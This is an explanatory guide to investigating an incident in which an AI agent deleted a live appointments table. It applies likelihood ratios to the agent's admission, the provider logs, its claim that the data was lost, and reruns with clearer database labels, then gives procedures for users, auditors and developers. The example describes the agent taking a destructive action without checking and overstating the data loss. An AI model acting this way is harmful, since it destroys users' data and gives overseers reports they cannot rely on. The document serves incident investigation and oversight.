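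Either the agent or an engineer working that afternoon could have deleted the table, and the manager at first considers these equally likely. In earlier tests, the agent admitted to deletions 95% of the time when it had made them and 19% of the time when it hadn't, so its admission has a likelihood ratio of 5. The cloud provider's log records the deletion under the agent's credential. The manager would expect that 98% of the time if the agent did it and 2% of the time if the engineer did, since the engineer could have borrowed the credential, so the log entry has a likelihood ratio of 49. Multiplying the two ratios gives odds of 245 to 1 that the agent deleted the table.

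The agent's statement about recovery is much weaker evidence. The provider makes nightly backups, so the manager first estimates a 20% chance that the data is gone. Agents like this one declare data lost 90% of the time when it is and 60% of the time when it isn't, so the statement raises the probability to 27%. A technician then restores the last backup into a separate database and recovers 11,940 of 12,000 appointments. The other 60 were made after the backup and may still be in confirmation emails.

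The agent's stated reason takes the most work to check. The manager starts by considering it equally likely that the agent mistook the live database for the test one and that it recognised the live database and went ahead anyway. The agent's reasoning from before the deletion mentions "the test DB". It would be twice as likely to write that if it had confused the two databases, though it could also have done so out of habit. The manager doesn't count the agent's later explanation as separate evidence because it probably came from rereading the same passage.

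An investigator reruns the agent 100 times with each of three database labels. The agent deletes the table 62 times with the original label, "db-main-2", 60 times with "db-main-3", and 9 times with a label that identifies the live database. The investigator thinks a drop like that is 90% likely if the agent had made a mistake, and 15% likely if it had recognised the database, since the new label might still have made it more cautious. By these estimates, the drop is 6 times as likely if the agent had made a mistake.

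| Claim | Starting probability | Evidence | Likelihood ratio | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent deleted the table | 50% | Admission to a neutral question | 5 | 83% |
| | | Provider's log | 49 | 99.6% |
| The data cannot be recovered | 20% | Agent's statement | 1.5 | 27% |
| | | Trial restoration | Direct test | False for 99.5% of the data |
| The agent mistook the live database for the test one | 50% | Reasoning written at the time | 2 | 67% |
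| | | Reruns with a clearer label | 6 | 92% |
| The agent is fully responsible | None | Apology | 1 | No change |

Multiplying odds can't settle the last claim. The agent apologised in every control conversation, even for deletions it hadn't made, so its apology isn't useful as evidence. The permission history shows that an engineer gave the agent full rights to the live database in March, and the company's own rules required a clear label. Those facts point to a problem with the company's setup. The reruns also show that, more than half the time, the model deleted a table in an ambiguously named database without checking, and its developer should know about that.

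The investigator can be highly confident that the agent deleted the table and that nearly all the data was recoverable. The full explanation, that the agent deleted the table because it mistook one database for another, has a probability of about 92% but deserves only moderate confidence, because that figure depends on two ratios the investigator estimated. If the ratio for the reruns were 3 and the early reasoning counted as no evidence, the probability would be 75%.

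### A procedure for users

1. Stop the agent and revoke its access, but leave the session open.
2. Copy the transcript before restoring anything, because a rollback may erase it.
3. Look for the action in a record that the agent couldn't change, such as the provider's log.
4. Try the restoration in a separate copy, whatever the agent says about recovery.
5. Ask what happened without mentioning a suspected fault, then ask for a list of everything the agent changed.
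6. Send the provider the session's identifier and the model version, and ask it to keep its records.

### A procedure for auditors

1. Get outside records directly from whoever keeps them, and find out who could have altered every other record.
2. Compare the log's latest hash with a copy held elsewhere. Then pick events at random from another source and check that the transcripts include them.
3. Write down each claim, the rival explanations and the starting probabilities before reading the agent's account.
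4. Question fresh copies of the transcript, using neutral, slanted and control questions.
5. Rerun the model with one factor changed, and add an irrelevant change for comparison.
6. Test any AI analyst on planted examples and check a random sample of its work by hand.
7. Give a confidence level for each claim, and list what the developer refused or removed.

### A procedure for developers

1. Store logs where agents can't write to them, and regularly send the latest hash to an outside party.
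2. When someone reports an incident, suspend deletion of the records and preserve the exact model, settings and environment.
3. Search for similar cases, including in transcripts that the first search would have left out.
4. Test the favoured explanation with reruns before announcing it, especially if it suits the company.
5. Let outside investigators run the model and examine its training, and agree in advance that they can publish.
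6. Release the evidence behind each conclusion, and date and explain any correction.
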